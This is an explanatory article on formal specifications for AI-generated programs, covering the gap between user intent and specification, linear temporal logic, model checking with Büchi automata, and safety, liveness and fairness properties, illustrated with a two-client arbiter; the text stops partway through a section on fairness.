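# Formal Specification Languages for AI-Generated Programs: Temporal Logic, Intent and the Limits of Proof

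## What a formal specification is and why machine-written code needs one

A formal specification uses a language with exact rules of meaning, usually some branch of mathematical logic, to state what a program may and may not do. Each sentence has only one meaning, so a machine can check whether a program complies with its specification. Engineers have mostly reserved the technique for systems where a fault could kill people or lose a great deal of money. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that specialises in the field, gives an aircraft's flight controls as an example of a part that justifies the effort and its entertainment system as one that needs less.

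English lacks this exactness even in short sentences. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could reasonably mean returning [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which drops any number that occurs more than once. A human programmer would ask which was meant, or would know from the job. A language model typically answers with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number, so a user who wanted the second result gets a program that runs and looks sensible but is wrong.

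The intent is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here the user wanted both 2s removed, but the request didn't say so. Lahiri writes this intent as two conditions. Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The list [1,2,3,4] breaks the first condition because the input has two 2s, while [1,3,4] meets both. Programmers call such conditions on a function's output postconditions. Together with conditions on the input, they form a contract.

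Specialists use the word "specification" more loosely than this. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports on a research seminar in September 2025 at which some participants counted nearly every software artefact as a specification, including the code. One working group discussed "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept the model's code with little or no reading. The group treated the whole history of prompts and feedback, up to the point where the user is satisfied, as the specification. The participants also noted that informal prompts work poorly for complex systems. A machine can check a program only against a specification in the narrower sense of a statement in a formal language.

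### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

A misread request does little harm if somebody reads the code carefully before it is used, but that is harder to count on now that AI writes so much of it. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at over 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025. Google (2026) said that AI generated 75% of its new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

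Nobody has a figure for how much code AI writes across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares the company figures with surveys, but they measure different things. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 979 people said that AI had written or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, but all of them already used AI at work. It is clear enough that the use of AI for coding is growing. Anthropic found, in a study of how people use its coding tool, that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

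The quantity of code matters more to a reviewer than the share. According to the filing, average daily code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. For the previous quarter, Anthropic had reported eight times for the typical engineer. Montoro points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", so part of the increase may come from how the code was counted. If the figure is taken at face value, a reviewer who spent an hour a day on one colleague's changes in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read them with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company already uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai and found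 that this reviewer would have detected about one in three of them.

Evidence of a review crisis in public projects is mixed. Programmers there propose a change as a "pull request", which others can inspect before it joins the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That figure alone exaggerates the neglect, because in projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, 29% of the AI-written ones went without review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Among the reviewed requests in those projects, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones, and AI reviewers took part in all the others.

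Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agent-written requests merged with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which is the usual rate for human work. But for 40.1% of the agent-written requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent; the matching figure for human requests was 21.5%. How agent-written code compares with human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

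Each review does not seem to be getting easier either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Lahiri suggests that errors in AI-generated code are harder to spot than those in code written by hand because AI-generated code compiles, looks right and often passes a few tests.

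A specification can give people less to read than the program itself. The program may run to thousands of lines and change daily, while the statement of what it must do may fit on a page and stay the same for a year. For this reason, Lahiri proposes that models should help turn requests into specifications as well as code.

### A small arbiter, its states and its traces

Removing duplicates is a single calculation. A list goes in, a list comes out, and the program stops. Many programs are not supposed to stop, and they need a richer kind of specification. Suppose someone asks a model to write an arbiter, a small program that shares one resource between two clients. The resource could be a printer, a file or a stretch of memory. A client that wants it makes a request, and the arbiter responds with a grant. Call the requests r1 and r2, and the grants g1 and g2. The person asking has two requirements:

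- The arbiter must never grant the resource to both clients at once.
- The arbiter must eventually answer every request with a grant.

Other trades have long used the first rule. Galois gives the railway version, that only one train may be on a track at a time, as an example of a broad requirement that engineers then refine into signals and interlocks.

Stating such requirements formally requires terms for describing a program as it runs. A program's state is the value of everything it keeps track of at one moment. For example, one state of the arbiter is "client 1 is requesting, client 2 is not, nobody has the resource". An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about a state. The arbiter has four: r1 ("client 1 is requesting"), r2 ("client 2 is requesting"), g1 ("client 1 has the resource") and g2 ("client 2 has the resource"). If nothing else about the arbiter matters, it has 16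 possible states, and the first requirement forbids the four in which g1 and g2 are both true.

A trace is the sequence of states that one run passes through. One run of the arbiter might begin like this:

| Step | r1 | r2 | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | no |

Client 1 requests the resource and gets it at the next step. Client 2 requests it in the meantime and gets it two steps later. The arbiter is not designed to stop, so logicians treat its traces as infinite. A specification then divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

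A checker can test the first requirement by looking at each state in a trace separately. The second ties a state to some later state, with no limit on how much later, which a postcondition like the one for the list can't express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it using operators for "always" and "eventually". Writing the second requirement in LTL also means settling questions that the English sentence leaves open, such as whether the arbiter still has to grant client 1's request if the client withdraws it before the arbiter responds.

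### Testing, run-time checks and proof

Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, for instance that no run of the arbiter reaches a state with two grants. Lahiri distinguishes several ways of doing this by how many inputs each one covers.

Testing covers only the inputs someone chose to try. Galois gives the example of a nuclear reactor's temperature monitor, with a function that returns true for any reading below 2200 and false otherwise. A tester tries a few values below the limit, a few above it, and the limit itself. If the function handles those correctly, the tester still has to assume that it handles the rest, and an ordinary integer variable can take about 4.3 billion values. A test of the arbiter likewise covers only a chosen pattern of requests over a limited number of steps.

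A run-time check covers the inputs that occur in real use. The programmer builds the condition into the program, which evaluates it during every execution. This catches cases that no tester thought of, but it slows the program somewhat and catches errors only as they happen. A run-time check for double grants, for example, reports the error only once both clients have the resource.

A proof covers every possible input, or every possible run, before the program goes into use. For the temperature function, an engineer writes a contract that requires the result to be true for readings under 2200 and false for readings of 2200 or more. A tool turns the function and the contract into a mathematical problem and tries to show that the contract holds for all readings at once. Galois compares this with Pythagoras' theorem, which mathematicians proved for all right triangles without measuring each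 one.

Engineers have several tools for this. A model checker searches all behaviours of a model of the program for one that breaks the specification. Given the arbiter, it explores every state the program can reach, and if it finds one with two grants, it returns the trace that leads there. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formal proof that a person or an AI has written. For the arbiter, the proof might show that the program starts with no grants and that no single step can take it from zero or one grants to two. The model checker explores the states automatically, but there may be too many to explore. The number of states matters less with a proof assistant, because one argument can cover them all, but someone has to find that argument.

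### What a proof leaves open

Testing, run-time checking and proof all compare the program with the specification, but none of them compares the specification with the intent. A proof can therefore show that code meets its specification even when the specification is wrong.

If the specification in the earlier list example had required the result to contain every number in the input, once each, and nothing else, the usual one-line program would meet it. A tool could prove this for every list of integers, but the user who wanted [1,3,4] would still get [1,2,3,4].

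Lahiri's two conditions are better but still incomplete. The list [1,1,3,4] passes both, because 1, 3 and 4 each occur exactly once in the input and all of them are in the result. Neither condition limits how often a number may occur in the result, so a program for removing duplicates could meet this specification and still return a duplicate. The conditions also don't specify the order of the numbers, which may matter to the person who asked for the program.

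The reactor contract has a different weakness. It repeats the comparison already in the code, so if 2200 is the wrong limit, it is wrong in both places and the proof still succeeds. The contract also has no lower limit, so it treats a reading of minus 5,000 degrees as valid, and the proof covers that reading even though it could only come from a broken sensor.

Engineers use the term validation for the missing comparison between specification and intent. It is harder to mechanise than verification because the intent is in somebody's head. Lahiri holds that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is correct. Tests and other tools can help the user notice a mistake, as the list [1,1,3,4] does here, but they have no independent record of the intent to check against. Chechik and colleagues concede that, after decades of work on what to do with specifications, their field understands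 little about what makes one correct or how to confirm that it reflects what the user meant.

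## Linear temporal logic: its operators, meaning and use in model checking

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions, such as r1 and g1, using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about programs that are not meant to stop.

Until then, most work on correctness had dealt with programs that finish and return a result, like the function for removing duplicates. Pnueli observed that halting is abnormal for an operating system. A postcondition is of little use for such a system, because "if the program stops, its result is correct" is true of any operating system that never stops, even one that never responds to its users.

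Pnueli reduced the existing ideas of correctness to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every run. For example, a resource is never granted to two clients at once. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow at some point. Pnueli's main example of eventuality was that an operating system answers every request for a resource, which is also the arbiter's second requirement.

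Earlier work, some of it Pnueli's own, had stated such properties with explicit times: for every time t1 at which a request arrives, there is a time t2, no earlier than t1, at which the system grants it. Pnueli found this more powerful than necessary and adopted a logic that philosophers had developed for the tenses of ordinary language. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces that logic to Arthur Prior, who worked on it in the 1950s because he was interested in free will and foreknowledge. Prior's formulas contain no clock times. They are true or false relative to an implicit "now", which operators shift into the future or the past. Vardi calls Pnueli's paper the "big bang" for the use of temporal logic in program correctness.

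Pnueli conceded that simple programs do not need temporal logic. In a deterministic program that runs from top to bottom, the current line and the values of the loop counters show exactly how far the run has got. A program that cycles forever returns to the same line repeatedly, so its location no longer shows how far the run has got.

### Operators and their truth conditions

An LTL formula is true or false at a particular position of a trace. Positions start at 0, so the first row of the arbiter's trace in the previous section is position 0. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces do.

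Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are the combinations in this table:

| Formula | Name | True at position i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not | φ is false at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | φ and ψ are both true at i |
| φ ∨ ψ | or | at least one of φ and ψ is true at i |
| φ → ψ | implies | φ is false at i, or ψ is true at i |
| X φ | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position j ≥ i |
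| G φ | always | φ is true at every position j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i |

Some of these operators can be defined from the others. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi takes only X and U as basic. F φ is then short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does.

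Because j may equal i, the future in LTL includes the present, so F g1 is true at a position where client 1 already has the resource. *Verification*, a handbook chapter by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, defines F in the same way, but then explains a formula of the form G(r1 → F g1) as if the grant had to come strictly later than the request. By the chapter's own definition, a grant at the same position is enough.

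Pnueli's 1977 logic had only F and G. The paper mentions a requirement that falls outside invariance and eventuality: if one user asks for a resource and a second user asks later, the second must not get it first. "Until" makes this easy to write for the arbiter:

G((r1 ∧ ¬r2 ∧ ¬g2) → (¬g2 U g1))

Whenever client 1 is requesting and client 2 is neither requesting nor holding the resource, client 2 must stay without it until client 1 gets it. The U operator also requires that client 1 eventually gets it. With the weak operator W in its place, the formula still forbids client 2 from getting the resource first, but an arbiter that never grants anything would satisfy it. Notation varies between papers. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, uses U for the weak operator, so a formula copied from there into a modern tool would require more than its author meant.

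### The arbiter's requirements on two traces

In LTL the arbiter's two requirements become:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G(r1 → F g1), with a matching formula G(r2 → F g2) for client 2

The second also applies to withdrawn requests. If client 1 requests at one step and withdraws at the next, r1 was true at one position, so the arbiter must still give it a grant. The formula G(r1 → F(g1 ∨ ¬r1)) lets a withdrawal cancel that obligation. Vardi's example of a request formula, G(r1 → (r1 U g1)), instead requires the request to stay up until the grant arrives, so a client that withdraws early makes it false, although the arbiter may have done nothing wrong.

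Consider two traces, listed by the propositions that are true at each position:

| Position | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1 | r1 |
| 1 | r1, g1 | r1, r2, g1 |
| 2 | r1 | r1, r2, g2 |
| 3 onwards | positions 1 and 2 repeat forever | position 2 repeats forever |

In trace A, client 1 requests the resource at every step and holds it at every second step. In trace B, client 1 holds it once, then client 2 takes it and never releases it. Both traces are infinite, but each eventually repeats a short loop forever, so a person or a program can evaluate any formula on them in finite time.

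The first requirement can be checked at each position without looking at later ones. In trace A, g2 is never true. In trace B, g1 is true only at position 1, and g2 only from position 2 onwards. So ¬(g1 ∧ g2) is true at every position of both traces, and both satisfy the formula.

For the second requirement, it is easiest to work from the inside out. In trace A, g1 lies inside the repeating part, so from any position another grant is still to come. F g1 is therefore true everywhere, which makes r1 → F g1 true everywhere, and the trace satisfies G(r1 → F g1). Trace B comes out differently:

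| Formula | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | true | true | true |
| g1 | false | true | false |
| F g1 | true | true | false |
| r1 → F g1 | true | true | false |
| G(r1 → F g1) | false | false | false |

At position 2, client 1 is requesting and no grant ever follows. That one failure makes the formula with G false at position 0, so trace B violates the requirement. A person watching the run could not be sure of this without knowing that position 2 repeats forever, because the grant might still come after any number of steps.

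The same table shows what happens if the author forgets the outer G. Trace B satisfies r1 → F g1 because the formula is true at position 0. Without G, the formula covers only a request made at the start. Most arbiters start idle, with r1 false, which makes the shortened formula true whatever they do afterwards. Dropping the G from the first requirement causes a similar problem, because ¬(g1 ∧ g2) alone forbids a double grant only in the first state.

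The order of operators also matters. G F g1 means that from every position there is another grant to client 1 ahead, so client 1 gets the resource infinitely often. F G g1 means that from some position on, client 1 has the resource permanently. Trace A satisfies G F g1 but not F G g1, because client 1 keeps releasing the resource. If someone wants client 1 served again and again but writes F G g1 by mistake, the rule against double grants means that client 2 will, from some position on, never get the resource.

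### Looking backwards

Some requirements are more natural in the past tense. The arbiter should give the resource to client 1 only if client 1 has asked for it. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, define past operators that mirror F and U. Written with the letters O and S, they are:

- O φ ("once") is true at position i when φ is true at some position j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i.
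- φ S ψ ("since") is true at position i when ψ is true at some position j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i, and φ is true at every position k with j < k ≤ i.

The requirement is then G(g1 → O r1). Without past operators, the same rule can be written as ¬g1 W r1, which means that client 1 has no grant until it makes a request, which it may never do. Esparza and colleagues write this form out with U and G to require that a process enter a critical section only after trying to.

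Both versions are weaker than they look, because a single request at the start of the run permits every later grant. The "since" operator, S, allows a stricter rule, G(g1 → (g1 S r1)). Whenever client 1 has the resource, the client must have held it continuously since a request, so an old request cannot justify a new grant.

Laroussinie and colleagues discuss a similar trap with an alarm that should ring only if there has been a problem. If the alarm has a reset button, this specification still allows it to ring after a reset because of a problem that occurred before. They study an extra operator, "from now on", that discards the history before the current position. The operator makes the specification simple to fix, but in the worst case it raises the memory needed for checking from polynomial to exponential in the length of the formula.

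Ordinary past operators do not have that drawback. They also add no expressive power over whole traces, since for every formula with past operators there is a future-only formula that is true at position 0 of exactly the same traces. However, they can make some formulas much shorter. Laroussinie and colleagues proved this using the requirement that any position which agrees with position 0 on n given propositions must also agree with it on one more. The formula for this requirement grows in proportion to n with past operators but at least in proportion to 2 to the power n without them, so twenty propositions already mean a length on the order of a million. This difference matters in practice because people have to read specifications to judge whether they match the intent.

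### Model checking as a search for a cycle

A model checker has to cover all of an arbiter's traces, and there are infinitely many because clients can make requests in any pattern. According to Vardi's history, the logician Alonzo Church posed this problem for electronic circuits in 1957. Pnueli's paper already contained a method for checking requirements of the form G(p → F q) on programs with finitely many states. It deletes every state where q is true, then checks whether any infinite run from a state where p is true remains. The method Vardi sets out works for any LTL formula.

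Take a small arbiter with a fault in it. To keep the example short, its two clients always make their first requests together.

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | Idle, Waiting |
| Waiting | r1, r2 | Serving 1 |
| Serving 1 | r1, r2, g1 | Waiting, Serving 2 |
| Serving 2 | r2, g2 | Idle |

If client 1 makes another request right after its turn, the arbiter returns to Waiting and then serves client 1 again. It serves client 2 only when client 1 pauses. No state has two grants, and every request from client 1 leads to a grant, so the arbiter satisfies two of its three formulas. A test in which client 1 sometimes pauses would show client 2 being served too. The third formula, G(r2 → F g2), still has to be checked.

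The model checker first negates the formula. The negation is equivalent to F(r2 ∧ G ¬g2), which means that at some point client 2 requests the resource and from then on never has it. The traces that satisfy this are exactly the violations, so the arbiter is correct if it has no such trace.

Next, the checker turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace one state at a time and either accepts it or doesn't. An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite word and accepts if it finishes in one of its accepting states. A trace has no end, so Julius Richard Büchi, who introduced these machines in the early 1960s, used a different condition: the automaton must pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For F(r2 ∧ G ¬g2), two automaton states are enough:

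- Before is the starting state. On reading any program state, the automaton may stay in Before. If r2 is true and g2 is false in that program state, it may instead move to After.
- After is the accepting state. The automaton stays there as long as g2 is false. If g2 is true, it has no move and the attempt fails.

When a request arrives, the trace so far doesn't determine whether it will be answered, so the automaton has a choice of moves. It accepts a trace if some sequence of choices keeps it in After forever. Some formulas require such choices. Esparza and colleagues point out that no Büchi automaton without them accepts exactly the traces that satisfy F G p.

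The checker then runs the arbiter and the automaton side by side. It builds a graph whose nodes are pairs, each made of an arbiter state and the automaton state in which the automaton is about to read it. There are eight possible pairs, and the search starts from (Idle, Before). One path through the graph goes like this:

1. From (Idle, Before), the arbiter moves to Waiting and the automaton stays where it is, which gives (Waiting, Before).
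2. The automaton reads Waiting, where r2 is true and g2 is false, and moves to After. The arbiter moves to Serving 1, which gives (Serving 1, After).
3. Client 1 asks again, so the arbiter returns to Waiting. The automaton has read no g2 and stays in After, which gives (Waiting, After).
4. The arbiter moves to Serving 1 again, and the path is back at (Serving 1, After).

Steps 3 and 4 form a cycle that passes through an accepting state, and the arbiter can repeat it forever. The counterexample is the trace Idle, Waiting, Serving 1, Waiting, Serving 1 and so on, in which client 2 requests the resource from the second state onwards but never gets it. A programmer can see at once from this trace which step of the arbiter is at fault.

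Looking for cycles is enough because the graph is finite. An infinite path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit at least one of them twice, which makes a cycle. Conversely, any accepting cycle reachable from the start gives an infinite violating trace. Every faulty program of this kind therefore has a counterexample shaped like traces A and B, with a finite beginning followed by a loop.

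Suppose the programmer changes the arbiter so that client 2 always gets a turn after client 1. If client 1 requests the resource again immediately, the arbiter goes from Serving 1 to a new state in which both clients are requesting and client 2 has the resource, and then back to Waiting. Every state that follows Serving 1 now has g2 true, so the automaton gets stuck within two steps of entering After. The graph therefore has no accepting cycle, which proves that no run of this model starves client 2, whatever its length or the timing of the requests.

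Negating the formula before translating it into an automaton adds only one symbol and saves a great deal of work. The alternative is to build an automaton for the requirement itself and then complement it by constructing a second automaton that accepts everything the first rejects. The second automaton can be exponentially larger than the first, which may already be exponentially larger than the formula.

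### The cost of checking

Vardi gives the running time as proportional to |P| · 2^O(|φ|), where |P| is the size of the program's state graph and |φ| is the length of the formula. The exponential factor comes from the automaton, which may need that many states. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way.

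Esparza and colleagues report that the difficulty in practice comes from the program, because state graphs are enormous. The formula looks harder to handle in theory, but formulas are usually short and their automata rarely reach the worst-case size. An arbiter with a request and a grant for each of n clients has up to 4 to the power n combinations, before counting any internal variables. That is 16 for two clients and more than a trillion for twenty. A checker can build the graph piece by piece during the search and stop when it finds a violation, but to prove that there is none, this search has to cover every state the program can reach.

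The method also assumes a finite number of states. Vardi notes that many communication and synchronisation protocols meet this condition. A program with unbounded numbers or lists does not, so somebody first has to write a simplified model of it.

### What LTL cannot express

LTL can express more than its few operators suggest. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that temporal logic with "until" and "since" can express exactly what first-order logic can about the positions of a trace, which is anything that can be stated using "for every position", "for some position" and "earlier than". A later result showed that the future operators alone are just as expressive when formulas are evaluated at position 0. Deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula is much harder for first-order logic, however. Vardi reports that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time this takes, whereas for LTL the problem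 is PSPACE-complete.

But LTL cannot count steps in cycles. Suppose the arbiter must never grant client 2 at an even-numbered step, perhaps because a maintenance task uses those steps, while odd steps are unrestricted. If p stands for ¬g2, then p must hold at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses this requirement.

Two attempts to require p at every even position fail because they also constrain the odd positions. The formula p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p) makes p alternate between true and false, so it wrongly rejects a trace in which p is always true. The formula p ∧ G(p → X X p) carries p from each even position to the next, but if p is true at position 1, it also requires p at 3, 5 and every later odd position.

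Wolper's proof considers traces in which p is false at exactly one position. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces where p fails later than position n. For example, a formula with five "next" operators has the same truth value whether p fails at position 6 or position 7, even though only the second trace meets the requirement. Adding more "next" operators only moves the problem to later positions, and the other operators don't help because none of them distinguishes even positions from odd ones.

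Other formalisms can express the requirement that p hold at every other step, starting with the first. A regular expression can state it as "p, then anything, repeated forever", and a Büchi automaton needs only two alternating states. Wolper extended LTL with operators defined by simple grammars, which can express such patterns while keeping satisfiability PSPACE-complete. An engineer with an ordinary LTL model checker can instead add a variable q to the model that starts true and flips at every step, and then check G(q → p). That can double the number of states, and the result then depends on q flipping in step with the real arbiter.

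## Safety, liveness and fairness

A safety property states that something will not happen, as in the arbiter's rule against double grants. A liveness property states that something must happen, as in its rule about answering requests. Leslie Lamport (1977) named both kinds of property in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the idea came from Robert Floyd's 1967 method for programs that finish, which proves separately that any result is correct and that the program finishes. Lamport generalised both halves to programs that, like the arbiter, are not meant to stop.

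The informal wording does not always show whether a property is safety or liveness. "The arbiter must never ignore client 1 forever" is phrased as a prohibition, like a safety property, but it means the same as "the arbiter must eventually serve client 1", which is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) replaced the wording with a test that uses only the finite beginnings of traces.

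### Bad prefixes and good continuations

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of traces. A prefix of a trace is its first few states, for any finite number of them. Their definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. Such a prefix is a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

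In symbols, let σ be a trace, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one:

- Safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ P.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The rule against double grants, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), is a safety property. If a trace violates it, the part up to and including the first double grant is a bad prefix, because no later event can undo that grant.

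The response rule, G(r1 → F g1), is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be extended to a trace that satisfies it. Even if client 1 has been waiting for a million steps, adding one state in which client 1 has the resource, followed by idle states forever, produces such a trace. Trace B in the previous section, where client 2 takes the resource and never releases it, violates the formula but has no bad prefix.

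The continuation may be any sequence of states, including one that the arbiter could never produce. The definitions therefore classify requirements independently of the program being checked. Under them, a bad event happens at an identifiable moment, but a good event may consist of infinitely many steps, as in G F g1, which requires client 1 to get the resource infinitely often.

The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that allows every trace. If such a property excluded a trace, safety would require some finite prefix of that trace to have no allowed continuation, but liveness requires every finite prefix to have one.

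Alpern and Schneider separate safety from liveness because the two need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, such as "at most one client has the resource", which is true at the start and stays true after every step. A liveness proof needs a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. If the arbiter keeps a queue, the number of clients ahead of client 1 drops with each turn and cannot go below zero, so client 1's turn must come.

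### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness. The order-of-service rule in the previous section contained the formula ¬g2 U g1, which requires client 2 to go without the resource until client 1 gets it. A trace violates this formula if client 2 gets the resource before client 1 does, or if neither client ever gets it. A finite prefix of the trace can reveal the first violation but not the second.

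Each way of failing corresponds to one part of the formula:

¬g2 U g1 is equivalent to (¬g2 W g1) ∧ F g1

The part with W is a safety property because it only forbids client 2 from going first. F g1 is a liveness property because it only requires client 1 to get the resource at some point.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits like this, into a safety property and a liveness property that together allow exactly the same traces. The proof builds both parts from the original property P:

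1. Let C be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. C contains P, because each prefix of a trace in P can continue as that trace does.
2. C is a safety property. A trace outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other trace that starts with this prefix is outside C for the same reason.
3. Let L contain all the traces in P and all the traces outside C. A trace that belongs to both C and L must be in P, so C and L together allow exactly P.
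4. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence of states. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C, and so they are in L too.

C is the smallest safety property that contains P. Alpern and Schneider's own proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits. With a suitable notion of nearness between traces, safety properties are the closed sets, liveness properties are the dense sets, and C is the closure of P.

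For ¬g2 U g1, the construction gives ¬g2 W g1 as the safety part. Its liveness part is slightly weaker than F g1, because it also admits traces in which client 2 goes first and client 1 never gets a turn. The safety part excludes those traces, so either liveness part works, but F g1 is easier to read.

Classifying the formulas one at a time can mislead, though. F G g1 and F G ¬g1 are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider show that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. A specification made up entirely of liveness formulas can therefore rule out finite runs.

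### Deadlines and "eventually"

Suppose the arbiter must answer every request from client 1 within five steps. The requirement demands an action, so it sounds like liveness, but it is a safety property. Its bad prefixes end with a request followed by five more steps, with no grant to client 1 at any of those six positions. In LTL it is

G(r1 → (g1 ∨ X g1 ∨ XX g1 ∨ XXX g1 ∨ XXXX g1 ∨ XXXXX g1))

Replacing the number with "eventually" turns the requirement into a liveness property and removes any limit on the wait. If the arbiter takes one step per millisecond, a grant that arrives after a thousand years, or about 30 trillion steps, still satisfies F g1. Requiring a limit without specifying it, as in "there is some number n such that every request gets a grant within n steps", is also a liveness property, because after any finite wait, n could still turn out to be larger.

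Lamport wrote in 1977 that for real programs it isn't enough to prove that something must eventually happen. He sketched a way to calculate a time limit from the program's structure and the speed of its processes, but doubted that such a simple approach could capture the complexity of a real implementation. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) defends liveness on practical grounds. A program has to finish eventually to finish on time, and proving that it finishes is easier than proving a time limit. Writing the proof also shows what has to happen first, which helps an engineer judge how long the program will take. A model checker finds errors but doesn't provide that understanding.

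An engineer with a real deadline should write it into the specification. Meeting it also satisfies the "eventually" version, and a missed deadline is visible while the program runs. But the number needs a justification, because an arbitrary one may be impossible to meet. If client 2 may print for 200 steps without interruption, no arbiter can serve client 1 within five steps of every request and also avoid double grants. Converting a limit in steps to seconds also requires knowing how long a step takes. If nobody can justify a number, "eventually" at least rules out an arbiter that leaves a client waiting forever.

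It is also possible to limit turns instead of time. van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck (2026), in *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers*, list three requirements of increasing strength for programs that share a resource. For the arbiter they amount to this:

| Requirement | Meaning for the arbiter |
|---|---|
| Deadlock freedom | If some client is waiting, some client eventually gets the resource |
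| Starvation freedom | Every client that waits eventually gets the resource |
| Bounded bypass | Starvation freedom, plus a limit on how many turns others get while a client waits |

The faulty arbiter in the previous section kept serving client 1, so it was free of deadlock but not of starvation. Bounded bypass could require that client 2 get at most one turn while client 1 waits, however long that turn lasts. This limit is a safety property, so on its own it would permit an arbiter that serves nobody.

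The term "deadlock freedom" is used for two different properties. Alpern and Schneider list it as a safety property, meaning that the program never reaches a state in which everything is stuck. In the table, it refers to a liveness property. Lamport calls this second use a misuse, although it is the usual one for programs of this kind.

### The arbiter that does nothing

An arbiter that ignores all requests, so that g1 and g2 are false in every state, satisfies G ¬(g1 ∧ g2). It also satisfies ¬g2 W g1, since client 2 never goes first, and G(g1 → O r1), since it never makes a grant without a request. A developer who gives a coding model only these three formulas and accepts any program that provably meets them would have to accept this arbiter.

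A program that does nothing violates the formula G(r1 → F g1) if client 1 makes a request. It would also violate a deadline. Deadlines are safety properties, which is why Lamport says only that such a program satisfies "most" safety properties.

Liveness formulas are also insufficient on their own. An arbiter that grants the printer to both clients at every step satisfies them, because it answers every request immediately, but the clients' pages come out mixed together. The specification needs the safety rule against double grants to exclude this arbiter, and the response rules to exclude one that never grants the printer at all.

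Checking liveness can also expose mistakes in the model of the program. If the engineer leaves out the step in which the arbiter makes a grant, every check for double grants will pass. The failure of G(r1 → F g1) is then the first sign that something is missing. Lamport recommends liveness checks partly for this reason.

### Weak and strong fairness

The corrected arbiter in the previous section gave client 2 a turn after each of client 1's turns, and every turn lasted exactly one step. Real clients keep a printer for as long as the job takes. To model this, we can let the arbiter stay in the state Serving 1 for any number of steps. The model then has a trace in which client 1 never releases the printer, and the model checker returns it as a counterexample to G(r2 → F g2). No change to the arbiter can fix this, because if client 1 keeps the printer forever, any arbiter that serves client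 2 must make a double grant.

Liveness proofs therefore usually assume that certain traces do not occur in reality. Lamport's 1977 paper excluded runs that always choose the same process, and noted that they make no difference to safety. In earlier work, van Glabbeek and colleagues put off checking liveness because the model checker kept finding "spurious counterexamples". In many of these, one process repeated a waiting loop forever while another never moved, though nothing blocked it.

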